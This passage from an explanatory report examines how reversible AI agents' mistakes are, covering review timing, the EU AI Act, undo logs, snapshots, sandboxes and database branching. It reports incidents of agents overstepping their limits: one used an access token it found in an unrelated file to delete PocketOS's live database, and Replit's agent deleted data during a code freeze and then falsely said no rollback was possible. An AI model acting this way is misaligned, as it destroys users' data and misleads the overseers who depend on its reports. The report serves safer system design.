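A reviewer can also act on mistakes that happened to do no harm. In another of Shavell's examples, someone gains 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm won't deter a person who owns less than 500, because a 10% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of less than 50. A certain penalty of 100 for the act itself can deter someone who owns only 50. Companies therefore have a reason to check an agent's logs for emails that nearly went to the wrong client and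 deletions that did no harm only because a backup existed, since they would have much less to learn from if they waited for complaints.

### When people approve actions badly

Defenders of late review can reply that prior approval often fails too, and not only because of approval fatigue. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a question like "shall I proceed?" may leave out the details that matter. Before an agent buys a plane ticket, for instance, the customer should see the exact itinerary, the final price, the travelers and the restrictions.

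If a person who approves actions in advance stops a share a of the harmful ones, the average remaining loss is L × (1 − a). With the numbers above and a 48-hour undo window, late review removes 76% of the loss, so prior approval does better only if it stops more than 76% of harmful actions. With a 30-minute window, prior approval has to stop only about 9%. When recovery is impossible, late review can't reduce the loss at all, so an approver who stops even 1% of harmful actions prevents more harm.

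Prior approval isn't always better than later review, even for actions that could do a lot of damage. A company with dependable backups may be right to let an agent reorganize its files and have someone review the result the next morning, when they have time to do it properly. That person's attention is more useful before the agent emails a thousand customers. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checking before the agent acts when a change is consequential and hard to reverse, when the agent is very uncertain, or when the action affects people who never delegated anything to it.

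A company can improve a careless approval process by sending fewer requests, showing better information or giving the job to someone with more time. These changes don't help when someone reviews an irreversible action after it has happened, because the reviewer can only recommend changes for next time.

### The model and its setting

Whether an agent's mistake does lasting harm often depends on things outside the AI model, such as backups, permissions and the reviewer's working hours. This bears on a dispute about whether safety is a property of the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it.

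Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder with a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the model that writes the email never sees. The model could therefore refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write any email at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the best defenses are outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail and blocks known harmful addresses.

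Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is far easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to build safety into the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together, and may be able to compare them with a past attack. Patil and colleagues make a similar point about judging results. But the remedies Narayanan and Kapoor mention, suspending accounts and prosecuting people, stop or deter further attacks and don't help someone who has already given her password to a thief.

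Reversibility partly supports their view, because testing the model alone can't show whether the guesthouse has a backup of its bookings. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar point about permissions, sandboxes, checkpoints and snapshots, none of which is part of the language model itself.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures, including accidents. They look beyond the model because it lacks context, but that reason is often weaker when an agent makes a mistake in its own work. A model that writes a phishing email doesn't have access to the harmful web page, but the guesthouse agent had the dates of stay in the records it was about to delete. A more careful model could have checked those dates and found that nine of the guests hadn't arrived yet.

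Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket claims for either one don't help. Reversibility is one way to decide where a measure belongs. If nobody checks an action beforehand and nobody can undo it afterwards, the outcome depends on how the model tends to act, and the expected loss is the chance that it does the wrong thing multiplied by the harm. For example, an agent that sends 10,000 messages and addresses one in a thousand to the wrong person will cause ten disclosures.

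Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that somebody chose those conditions. The company could have held the messages for an hour, or not given the agent access to outgoing mail. Such precautions are right for many tasks, but waiting can also do harm. Suppose the guesthouse agent gets a fire alarm signal at three in the morning and the manager doesn't answer her phone. A message telling guests to leave the building can't wait for her approval, and nobody can undo the panic if the signal is false. The manager can prepare by installing better sensors and writing clear instructions, but at that moment the guests depend on the agent's judgment.

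### Reversing outputs under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

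These duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, for example because of their use in education or the administration of justice. A guesthouse's booking agent would probably not qualify. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that Article 14 suits agents. The EU wrote the Act before agents came into wide use, and they think its oversight rules rest on the naive assumptions that people can follow a system's behavior as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. A rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and they argue that this may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. An emergency switch that shuts an agent down after certain events works only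 if someone foresees those events and specifies them in advance.

Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about rollback are strongest where a system's output is itself an action. If a system recommends rejecting a student's application, an admissions officer can reverse the recommendation before the university sends a letter. If an agent has already sent the letter, the university would have to undo the rejection, and by then the student may have accepted a place elsewhere. Like a reviewer who arrives after ten payments, a stop button can prevent the eleventh but can't undo the first ten. But Gardhouse and colleagues analyze the law and don't test rollback systems, and their objection doesn't apply to agents whose changes a person can reliably reverse. A provider could reasonably treat Article 14 as a reason to build more such agents.

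The Act requires less of deployers, the organizations that use these systems. The provider has to build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The deployer has to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it when certain risks arise, and assign oversight to competent people. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, these duties don't clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the provider's more complex oversight measures. A provider might therefore specify a daily backup and a procedure for restoring it, but the deployer might never set up either.

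## Deletions: undo logs, snapshots and delayed deletion

When an agent asks a program to delete data, the program may erase them at once, or hide them and erase them later. In April 2026, the company PocketOS learned that its cloud provider used one method for deletions made through its website and the other for deletions made through its programming interface.

### PocketOS and the 48-hour window

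PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. It kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the live system for testing changes. According to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), the agent found a login mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that works like a disk. The volume held the live database.

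The agent did this with an access token it hadn't been given. It found the token, which works as a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains. He said in a post quoted in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* that he hadn't known it could also delete volumes. The deletion took a single request and, by his count, nine seconds.

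Railway published its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the website where they manage their systems, had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, Railway's interface for requests from other programs, and the API deleted volumes immediately with no way to undo it. Customers' automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authorized request. Anyone who had judged the risk by trying the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that the agent's deletions could be undone.

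The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane said that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database. Abdelwahab writes that the request set off further deletions, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's only other full copy was three months old. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of hardware failure or disaster, and it recovered the database. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the data had come back "apparently in full". Early stories that described months of data as wiped out, such as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, are out of date on that point.

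Recovering the data didn't undo the disruption its loss had already caused. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of who was coming to collect a car, and people began to reconstruct the bookings from payment logs, calendars and confirmation emails. Crane had noticed the deletion quickly and alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. If the API had had the dashboard's undo window, he could have reversed the deletion himself the afternoon it happened, before most of the rental firms needed their records.

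Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### Deletions inside a database

Abdelwahab writes that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours" (soft deletion is another name for delayed deletion). This applies to what Railway itself deletes, such as volumes and projects, but not to data that someone deletes inside a database while the volume remains.

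In May 2026, a Railway customer reported that a command had removed a whole group of tables from the live database of a children's science education business, including its bookings, customers and financial records. In the support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, started by docrocket-mad, the customer mentioned having read about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery, but was told that the two cases were very different. Railway had safeguards against the loss of a volume, but this volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command. Only the customer's own backups could have reversed it, and the dashboard showed none.

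The thread doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent with a login to the database could send the same command. It could do as much damage without deleting anything, for example by setting the price of every booking to zero. docrocket-mad was trying to rebuild the tables from the database's log of changes, and suggested that Railway set up automatic exports by default or clearly document what its backups don't cover.

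### Replit and a lost television season

PocketOS's customers suffered because nobody knew for days whether the data still existed. Jason Lemkin had a similar problem in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted his live database and wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. The agent did this during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing without his permission. By its own count, it wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

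In *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer about recovery. In response, Replit made the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions, and began automatically separating development databases from live ones. The separation should help more, because an agent confined to the development database can't delete the live one even if it misunderstands its instructions. The owner also needs a way to look up the available checkpoints without asking the agent.

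In October 2026, the Swedish production company Mastiff had nearly finished a season of the reality show *The Challenge* for the channel TV4 when the edited episodes disappeared from its server. Mastiff had a backup system, but it failed. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the newspaper's estimate that several hundred days of work were lost.

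The agent's part in this is disputed. TV4 first spoke of a technical fault, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and finally announced that its investigation had traced the deletion to "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a report in Russian. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of that investigation private. Nobody disputes that the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to some time in 2027. A working backup of the edit would have made the deletion a much smaller problem, whoever or whatever caused it.

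### An undo log for one record

An undo log like the one in Gray's databases can also reverse a change that an agent has finished and a person later rejects.

Suppose the guesthouse agent wants to change the arrival date of booking 318 from 12 June to 21 June.

1. The software reads the booking and writes a log entry with the booking number, the old date, the new date and the name of the agent.
2. It checks that the entry is safely on disk. If it isn't, the software refuses the change.
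3. It changes the date in the booking to 21 June.
4. If the manager rejects the change, the software checks that the date is still 21 June and writes 12 June back. If she accepts it, or the undo window closes, the software discards the entry.

The order of the steps matters because the computer can crash between any two of them. If it crashes after step 2, the log has an entry for a change that never happened, and restoring 12 June does no harm. If the software changed the date before writing the log, a crash in between would leave 21 June in the booking and no record of the old date.

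A deletion works the same way, except that the log has to keep the whole booking. Before undoing the deletion, the software checks that nobody has created another booking with the same number.

Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC makes a similar recommendation in IT Brew. He would let agents plan and track work but leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to a fixed script that also writes an "undo file". This file records either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it. Recording the original state is usually safer because restoring it twice by accident does no harm. Suppose booking 318 was moved from 12 June to 21 June. Resetting the date to 12 June gives the same result however often it runs, but an instruction to move the booking nine days earlier would put it on 3 June if it ran twice.

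The log adds a write to every change, and it takes up more space the longer the company keeps it. It also preserves data that someone may want erased, so if a guest asks the guesthouse to delete her passport number, the number stays in the log until the software discards the entry. A log covers only changes made through the software that keeps it, and an agent that deletes the whole volume also deletes any log stored there.

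### Snapshots, version history and delayed deletion

A snapshot records the state of a whole disk or database at one moment. Many storage systems avoid copying everything by keeping the old version of only those parts that change later. A snapshot can reverse changes that no undo log recorded, including damage that nobody fully understands. It also suits mass deletions, where restoring files one at a time would be tedious. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds.

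The older a snapshot is, the more a company loses by returning to it. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an experimental email system that took snapshots every ten minutes, every hour, every day and every week. The storage device could hold only 31, so the software thinned out the older ones, keeping up to 20 from the past day and the rest from as far back as a month. An administrator who noticed a mistake quickly could return to a point shortly before it, but after three weeks the nearest earlier snapshot might predate the mistake by several days.

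Version history keeps earlier versions of each file separately, so a reviewer can restore Friday's draft of a contract without moving every other document back to Friday. This takes extra storage, and it helps only if the software saved the version the reviewer needs. If an agent makes 30 edits between two saved versions, the reviewer can't restore the file as it was after the 12th edit.

With delayed deletion, the software hides the data, marks them as deleted and erases them after a fixed time. Removing the mark undoes the deletion, so recovery is fast even for a very large database. The company keeps paying for the storage until the data are erased, and private data stay on the disk longer than the person who deleted them may expect. The delay also has to fit the working hours of the people who review the agent's work. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window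 closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before anyone comes in at 9 a.m. on Monday.

Some companies now sell a combination of these methods for agents. IT Brew describes a "rewind" feature from the security company Rubrik that takes snapshots so customers can reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, settings and code. Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and other actions outside the company's control are harder to undo. On a smaller scale, a consultant set up a second agent at a cleaning firm to collect new records in a temporary space, where an employee can undo a change that seems to have overwritten a good record.

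### A backup the agent can't reach

PocketOS's ordinary backups appeared to vanish because the same request that deleted the database also affected them. A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent can't delete it, even with passwords or tokens that nobody meant the agent to have. Listing the agent's official tools wouldn't have revealed the danger at PocketOS, because the agent found the token it used in a file on the user's machine.

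The token in the PocketOS case covered the whole Railway account. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also offers tokens for one workspace or one project, and that customers can limit a project token to a single environment. With a token limited to staging, the agent could not have deleted the live database. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's design made it too easy to choose the account-wide token.

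He also recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service that stores no tokens on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. With this set, he writes, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claims too much. The fixed set rules out some requests, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. If it can also run commands on the user's computer, it can look for another way in, as the PocketOS agent did.

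Backups are safer in a separate account whose password isn't on any machine the agent can use. The backup software copies data out of the live system, and the storage blocks anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. Somebody should also restore a copy from time to time to check that it works. A company that only checks whether the backup job ran may discover, as Mastiff did, that it has nothing to restore.

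Agents can also do damage while trying to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. An agent helping with recovery should therefore be able to read the backups but not change them.

### Restoring old data without losing new work

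Restoring even a complete, well-protected backup can erase work people have done since the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested how well several undo methods handle later changes.

In the file tests, an agent's tool edited a short text file, and the researchers then tried three ways to reverse the edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the edit, and using a three-way merge. A three-way merge compares the saved original with the agent's version to find the agent's edit, then compares the agent's version with the current file to find what a colleague changed afterward. If the two sets of changes are in separate places, the merge can remove the agent's and keep the colleague's.

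Waghmare and Sufi tried each method in four situations with four versions of the text, which makes 48 observations. The four versions always gave the same result. The table shows three of the situations.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put it back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
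| A colleague edits another paragraph | Removes the agent's edit and the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edits the same line | Removes the agent's edit and the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

In the fourth situation, the software couldn't save a copy beforehand, so it didn't allow the agent's edit at all.

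Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the colleague had edited it after the agent. The three-way merge kept that work in all eight, but it removed the agent's edit only in the four where the two edits didn't overlap. In the other four, the agent's mistake stays in the file until a person reads both edits and decides what to keep.

The next tests covered Git, which programmers use to keep versions of their code, and SQLite, a small database program. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, for 32 observations, and got the same results when they repeated the whole set. Several standard undo commands turned out to depend on circumstances:

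- Undoing an ordinary Git commit, which is a saved version of the code, worked in both tests. But if the programmer had been in the middle of combining two lines of work, the undo lost Git's record that a merge was under way.
- When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, a command to remove the latest commit took away the colleague's and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.
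- Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it.

In the last of these, the database looked the same as before the agent acted, so a check that compared only the state before and after would have passed it. Seven of the 16 scenarios succeeded by that measure. Two of the seven only read data, and one was the scenario that lost the row.

SQLite's built-in rollback couldn't reverse the agent's updates because the tool committed each one before reporting back. The researchers instead used an undo log, which saved the old value and restored it only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This restored the row in all four tests where nobody had changed it again, including two where someone had changed a different row. In the two tests where someone had changed the same row, the undo command left the newer value in place.

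In the browser tests, recovery depended heavily on the saved copy. Waghmare and Sufi ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox and 20 in Safari, and repeated them all. A web page that saved a draft after every change restored the final text in all three browsers, whether the user reopened the closed tab or loaded the address again. A page that had saved only the first edit restored only that edit when the user loaded it again. In Chromium and Firefox, automatically saved text survived a restart under the same user profile but didn't appear under a separate one. Neither reopening the tab nor loading the address again recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor in any of the browsers.

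These are small tests with made-up data, and the researchers chose the scenarios to probe particular weaknesses. Waghmare and Sufi also built the recovery methods themselves, since their classification software doesn't make backups or restore anything. The counts therefore don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. In every test the later edit was complete before the recovery began, so the results also don't cover a colleague saving the file between the check and the restoration. But the researchers found several counterexamples, and one is enough to show that an undo command isn't safe in all circumstances.

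Saved copies may also apply to relatively few actions. In the researchers' collection of earlier agent runs, only 15 of the 59 actions that added text to a file met the conditions for restoring the file from a private copy. All 15 restorations worked in simulation.

### Rewind, repair and replay

Brown and Patterson had worked on the problem of later changes more than 20 years earlier, for email system operators. They cited estimates that operator mistakes caused roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. An operator who set up a spam filter badly could restore yesterday's backup, but everyone would lose the mail that had arrived since. Their system keeps snapshots and a log of every user request, and it recovers in three steps.

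1. Rewind: the operator returns the entire system to a snapshot from before the mistake.
2. Repair: she fixes the filter, or makes any other change she thinks necessary.
3. Replay: the system carries out the users' logged requests again, in order, with the repaired filter in place.

The log records what each user requested, such as delivering or deleting a message, and not what the faulty system did in response. Replaying recorded results would reproduce the wrongly filtered mailboxes. Brown and Patterson defined 13 kinds of email request and gave every message a permanent label, because the numbers that email programs use for messages can change. The same code handles requests in normal operation and during a replay, so its bugs are likely to show up before an emergency.

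The manager can also edit the log during the repair, which makes the method useful for agents. Suppose the guesthouse agent deletes the wedding guests' bookings at nine in the morning, and by noon the receptionist has taken three new ones. Restoring the 8:50 snapshot alone would recover the wedding bookings but lose the new ones. With a log, the manager can restore the snapshot, remove the agent's delete request from the log and replay the rest. Two of the new bookings go through. The third conflicts with a wedding guest's restored booking for room 4, which looked free only because of the agent's deletion.

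Two guests now have confirmations for room 4, and no replay can satisfy both. The manager has to compensate one of them, perhaps with a better room or a night at a nearby hotel.

Brown and Patterson expected such conflicts whenever someone outside the system had already seen the old state. Their software compares what each user saw the first time with what the replay produces. It ignores differences that nobody has seen, because many of these are intended results of the repair. If a message that a user has read disappears, the software puts a note of apology and explanation in the mailbox. If the replay tries to save a message to a folder that no longer exists, the software recreates the folder under "Lost&Found".

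A user's later decisions may also depend on what she saw. She might have deleted a message because of its contents, and the replay might then change those contents. The software can't determine whether she would still want to delete it, so it typically cancels the deletion, notifies her and lets her decide. Brown and Patterson apply this mainly to requests that destroy or overwrite something, so that in doubtful cases the system keeps too much data rather than too little.

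Failed deliveries are harder to handle. If a badly configured server rejects a message and the sender hears about it, she may phone the recipient or send the message somewhere else. Delivering the original during a replay could then cause confusion, so the software doesn't do it. To make this situation rare, the software delays the final failure notice, typically for four hours. The sender immediately gets a provisional notice that the delivery failed and that the system will keep trying. If the operator corrects the mistake within that time, the message still arrives.

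The prototype took about 25,000 lines of code, half of them specific to email. Brown and Patterson report that it slowed the email system only slightly and that one disk could hold days or weeks of the log. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later tested the tool with human participants and found that it made the service more dependable, though some of its behavior needed improvement.

The method works best when everyone reaches the system through a small set of well-defined requests, as with email or bookings. It works poorly for an agent that can run any command on a server, because a log entry for an arbitrary command doesn't record the command's purpose or which later requests depended on it. It also rewinds the whole system, so every user has to wait while one agent's mistake is repaired. The log also has to capture the relevant requests, and a log of booking requests would have shown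 nothing unusual when the agent at PocketOS deleted the storage underneath the database.

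## Deployments: sandboxes, staging environments and gradual release

Deployment puts a new version of a program into service. An agent that writes software can often deploy it too. The company normally still has the old version and can reinstall it, but this doesn't undo what the new version did while people were using it.

Suppose the company that makes the guesthouse's booking system asks an agent to add a discount for long stays. The old version stores a total price for each booking. The agent's version stores a price per night and converts existing bookings by dividing each total by the number of nights and rounding to the nearest euro. A guest's seven-night booking, agreed at €500, now has a stored price of €71 per night.

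The company deploys this on Tuesday, finds out on Wednesday that everyone is getting the discount, and reinstalls the old version. The old version treats the nightly price of €71 as the total for the week. Multiplying it by seven gives only €497, because rounding removed the other €3. A snapshot from Monday would restore the €500, but it wouldn't include the bookings guests made on Tuesday evening, and those guests already have confirmations at the wrong price. Some receptionists have also downloaded a matching phone app, which will keep sending prices per night until they replace it.

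### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, before AI agents could release software, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty deployment. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for the router so that it could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never removed it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete,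 and didn't test the function again.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked. On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of stock and sold $3.15 billion of stock that it would have to buy back.

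Knight installed the code in stages but got no warning of the fault, because the exchange's program didn't begin until 1 August. Until then, the updated servers had no orders of the new kind to process. A gradual release reveals a fault only if the early stages include the conditions that trigger it.

Going back to the old code made things worse, because the orders reaching it had changed. While the router was still sending orders, Knight's staff uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg as well.

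Even a perfect rollback would have stopped only the router and left Knight with the unwanted positions. Knight could get rid of them only through further trades, and those trades produced the loss. Some other traders also got worse prices than they otherwise would have. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Knight had a chance to correct the eighth server before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed a large position building up, but their monitoring tool wasn't connected to the router and couldn't stop it. The SEC concluded that a check of the deployment by a second person could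 have prevented the loss. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

### From a branch to forty guesthouses

If an agent works on a copy of the live system, a company can let it finish and still review the work before it affects anyone. If the reviewer rejects the work, she deletes the copy. Because the live system hasn't changed, she doesn't need an undo log, and she can review Friday's work on Monday without missing an undo window.

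The discount could reach customers in five steps:

1. The agent writes its change on a branch, a separate line of versions that leaves the shared code as it was. The company can delete the whole branch. Nothing is final except the cost of the work and anything the agent sent elsewhere while doing it.
2. The agent runs the program in a sandbox with invented bookings. The company can discard the files, the test database and the running programs. If the sandbox is properly closed, only the computing time is gone.
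3. The company installs the branch in a staging environment with a copy of last night's bookings and runs the price conversion. A reviewer sees that a €500 stay has become a €497 stay and sends the change back. The converted copy is disposable, but if staging can send email or charge cards, those messages and charges are real.
4. After the agent corrects the conversion, a reviewer reads the change and merges it into the shared code. She can still reverse the merge with another commit, though colleagues may have started building on it. Customers notice nothing yet, unless the company has set up its systems to release every merge automatically. In that case, approving the merge also means approving the release.
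5. The company turns on the new version for 40 of its 4,000 guesthouses, which programmers call a canary release. It can return those 40 to the old version. The bookings they took, the confirmations they sent and the money they collected are final, and someone has to correct any mistakes one by one. The other 3,960 guesthouses have nothing to correct.

The company can make the last step easier to reverse by keeping the old total and storing the price per night next to it. If the new version also keeps the totals up to date, the old version will still have the numbers it needs. The company should delete the totals only when it is sure it won't need to go back to the old version.

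How many customers the first group needs depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault affects a share f of customers, and the company picks n of them at random, the chance that the group includes at least one affected customer is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the discount goes wrong only for guesthouses that charge per person, which are 2% of the total, a group of 40 has about a 55% chance of including one, while a group of 200 has a 98% chance. The fault would affect about four guesthouses in the larger group, compared with 80 in a full release.

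This assumes that someone notices when a guesthouse gets a wrong price, and that the trial lasts long enough. A fault in the month-end invoices won't appear in a trial that runs from the 3rd to the 10th. It also assumes that the trial's participants are chosen at random, but companies often start with volunteers, who may not be typical.

### Copies that share their data

At the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many database branches (trial copies) as humans and rolled back 50 times as often, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Copying a large system for every attempt would be slow and expensive.

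Copy-on-write storage can give an agent its own copy of a set of files without duplicating most of the data. A new copy starts as an empty layer on top of the original. When the agent reads a file it hasn't changed, the storage software fetches the original. When the agent changes a file for the first time, the software copies that file into the new layer and makes the change there. When the agent deletes a file, the software adds a marker that hides the original. Discarding the agent's work means deleting the layer, and accepting it means applying the layer's changes to the original.

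In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe BranchFS, a file system of this kind that they built for agents. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original held 100 files or 10,000. Accepting a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. These are medians from ten trials on a single computer, in what Wang and Zheng call a preliminary evaluation.

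BranchFS also captures changes made through shell commands, such as installing a package. Wang and Zheng note that Claude Code's snapshots of individual files don't include these changes.

BranchFS lets several agents try different solutions on separate branches. When someone accepts one, BranchFS invalidates the others because they started from files that have since changed. It also makes the original files read-only while branches exist, to prevent conflicting edits. That works for a programmer's project folder, but not for a guesthouse's booking system, which has to keep taking bookings during a review.

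If a sandbox rolls back only its files, a running program may continue working from data in memory that no longer exists on disk. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox that saves and restores files and memory together. In the paper's measurements, each step of a coding agent changed an average of 12.2% of the memory and about 0.005% of the file data, so DeltaBox records only the differences.

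The method was compared with others by replaying an agent's attempts to repair bugs in open-source software. In each run, the agent returned to an earlier state about 28 times.

| Method | Average time to save a state | Average time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |
| E2B, a sandbox that saves a whole virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, which also saves a whole virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
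| Copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier actions | 313 ms, once per run | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the language model generates the next step, so the agent doesn't have to wait. Saving and restoring added 1% to 2% to the running time with DeltaBox, but took up 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. DeltaBox's developers ran these tests on the kind of work they designed it for.

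Dong and colleagues had in mind agents that search through many possible solutions, and the training of those agents. Software judges the attempts, so milliseconds matter. A person who spends ten minutes reading a change won't notice whether a restore takes two milliseconds or half a second. Even the slower sandboxes are fast enough for human review, so speed is a weak reason to let an agent work directly on a live system.

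### Branches of a database

Databases can use copy-on-write as well. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a customer database. The agent creates a branch, B1, and adds an empty column for the tier. From B1 it creates B2, where it fills in the column by applying thresholds to each customer's past payments. Tests show that nearly everyone has landed in the lowest tier, but no customer is affected because the tiers exist only in B2. The agent returns to B1, creates B3 from it and fills in the column with different thresholds. This time the tests pass, so the agent merges B3 into the main database and deletes the other two branches.

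In this example, the agent decides when to merge. Tests can catch a lopsided distribution but may not reveal that the sales department had promised certain customers the top tier. If the merge waits for a person's approval, that person can review the whole result while it is still on a branch.

Ang and colleagues tested six ways of branching a database on five kinds of agent work, with a limit of two hours for each. None completed all five. Neon, a cloud service, gives each active branch its own computing resources. It finished only 25 of the 100 steps in the software development test because it allowed only 20 active branches at once. Dolt, which stores versions in a tree of shared data, completed that test. Neon took about 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. But Dolt's reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated, and in the worst case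 they were 4,000 times slower than Neon's.

Dolt also kept the full history of branches the test had deleted, while Neon freed the space. A company that tests with guests' real data should know whether deleting a branch in its database also erases the data in it.

Newer systems have reduced some of this overhead. In tests reported in *Git4Data* (2026), 1,000 agents each branched the same database at the same time, and the branching itself added almost no overhead. The main limits were shared computing power and storage access. When the amount of data grew tenfold, the software development and data cleaning tests slowed by at most a factor of 3.2.

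Many applications keep their data in more than one data store. A booking system might keep its bookings in one database and a search index in another. If the agent branches only the bookings, its tests may read an outdated index or write to the live one. *Chronos* (2026) describes software that branches several data stores together.

### What a copy can hide

By the time someone approves the discount, the live database contains bookings that weren't in the staging copy. The company usually runs the approved conversion again on the live database, because replacing the live data with the tested data would erase the new bookings. Suppose a guesthouse has since rented out its breakfast room for an afternoon and entered it as a stay of zero nights. The conversion tries to divide by zero and stops, though it worked in staging.

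Testing without real users can also hide faults. A reviewer who knows how the discount works may never click "back" halfway through a booking, as real guests often do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly says that tests of AI models will never perfectly match actual use. After giving some of its staff access to a model designed for very long tasks, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its earlier tests hadn't caught. It paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before letting staff use the model again. Limiting access to some staff didn't make all of the model's actions reversible.

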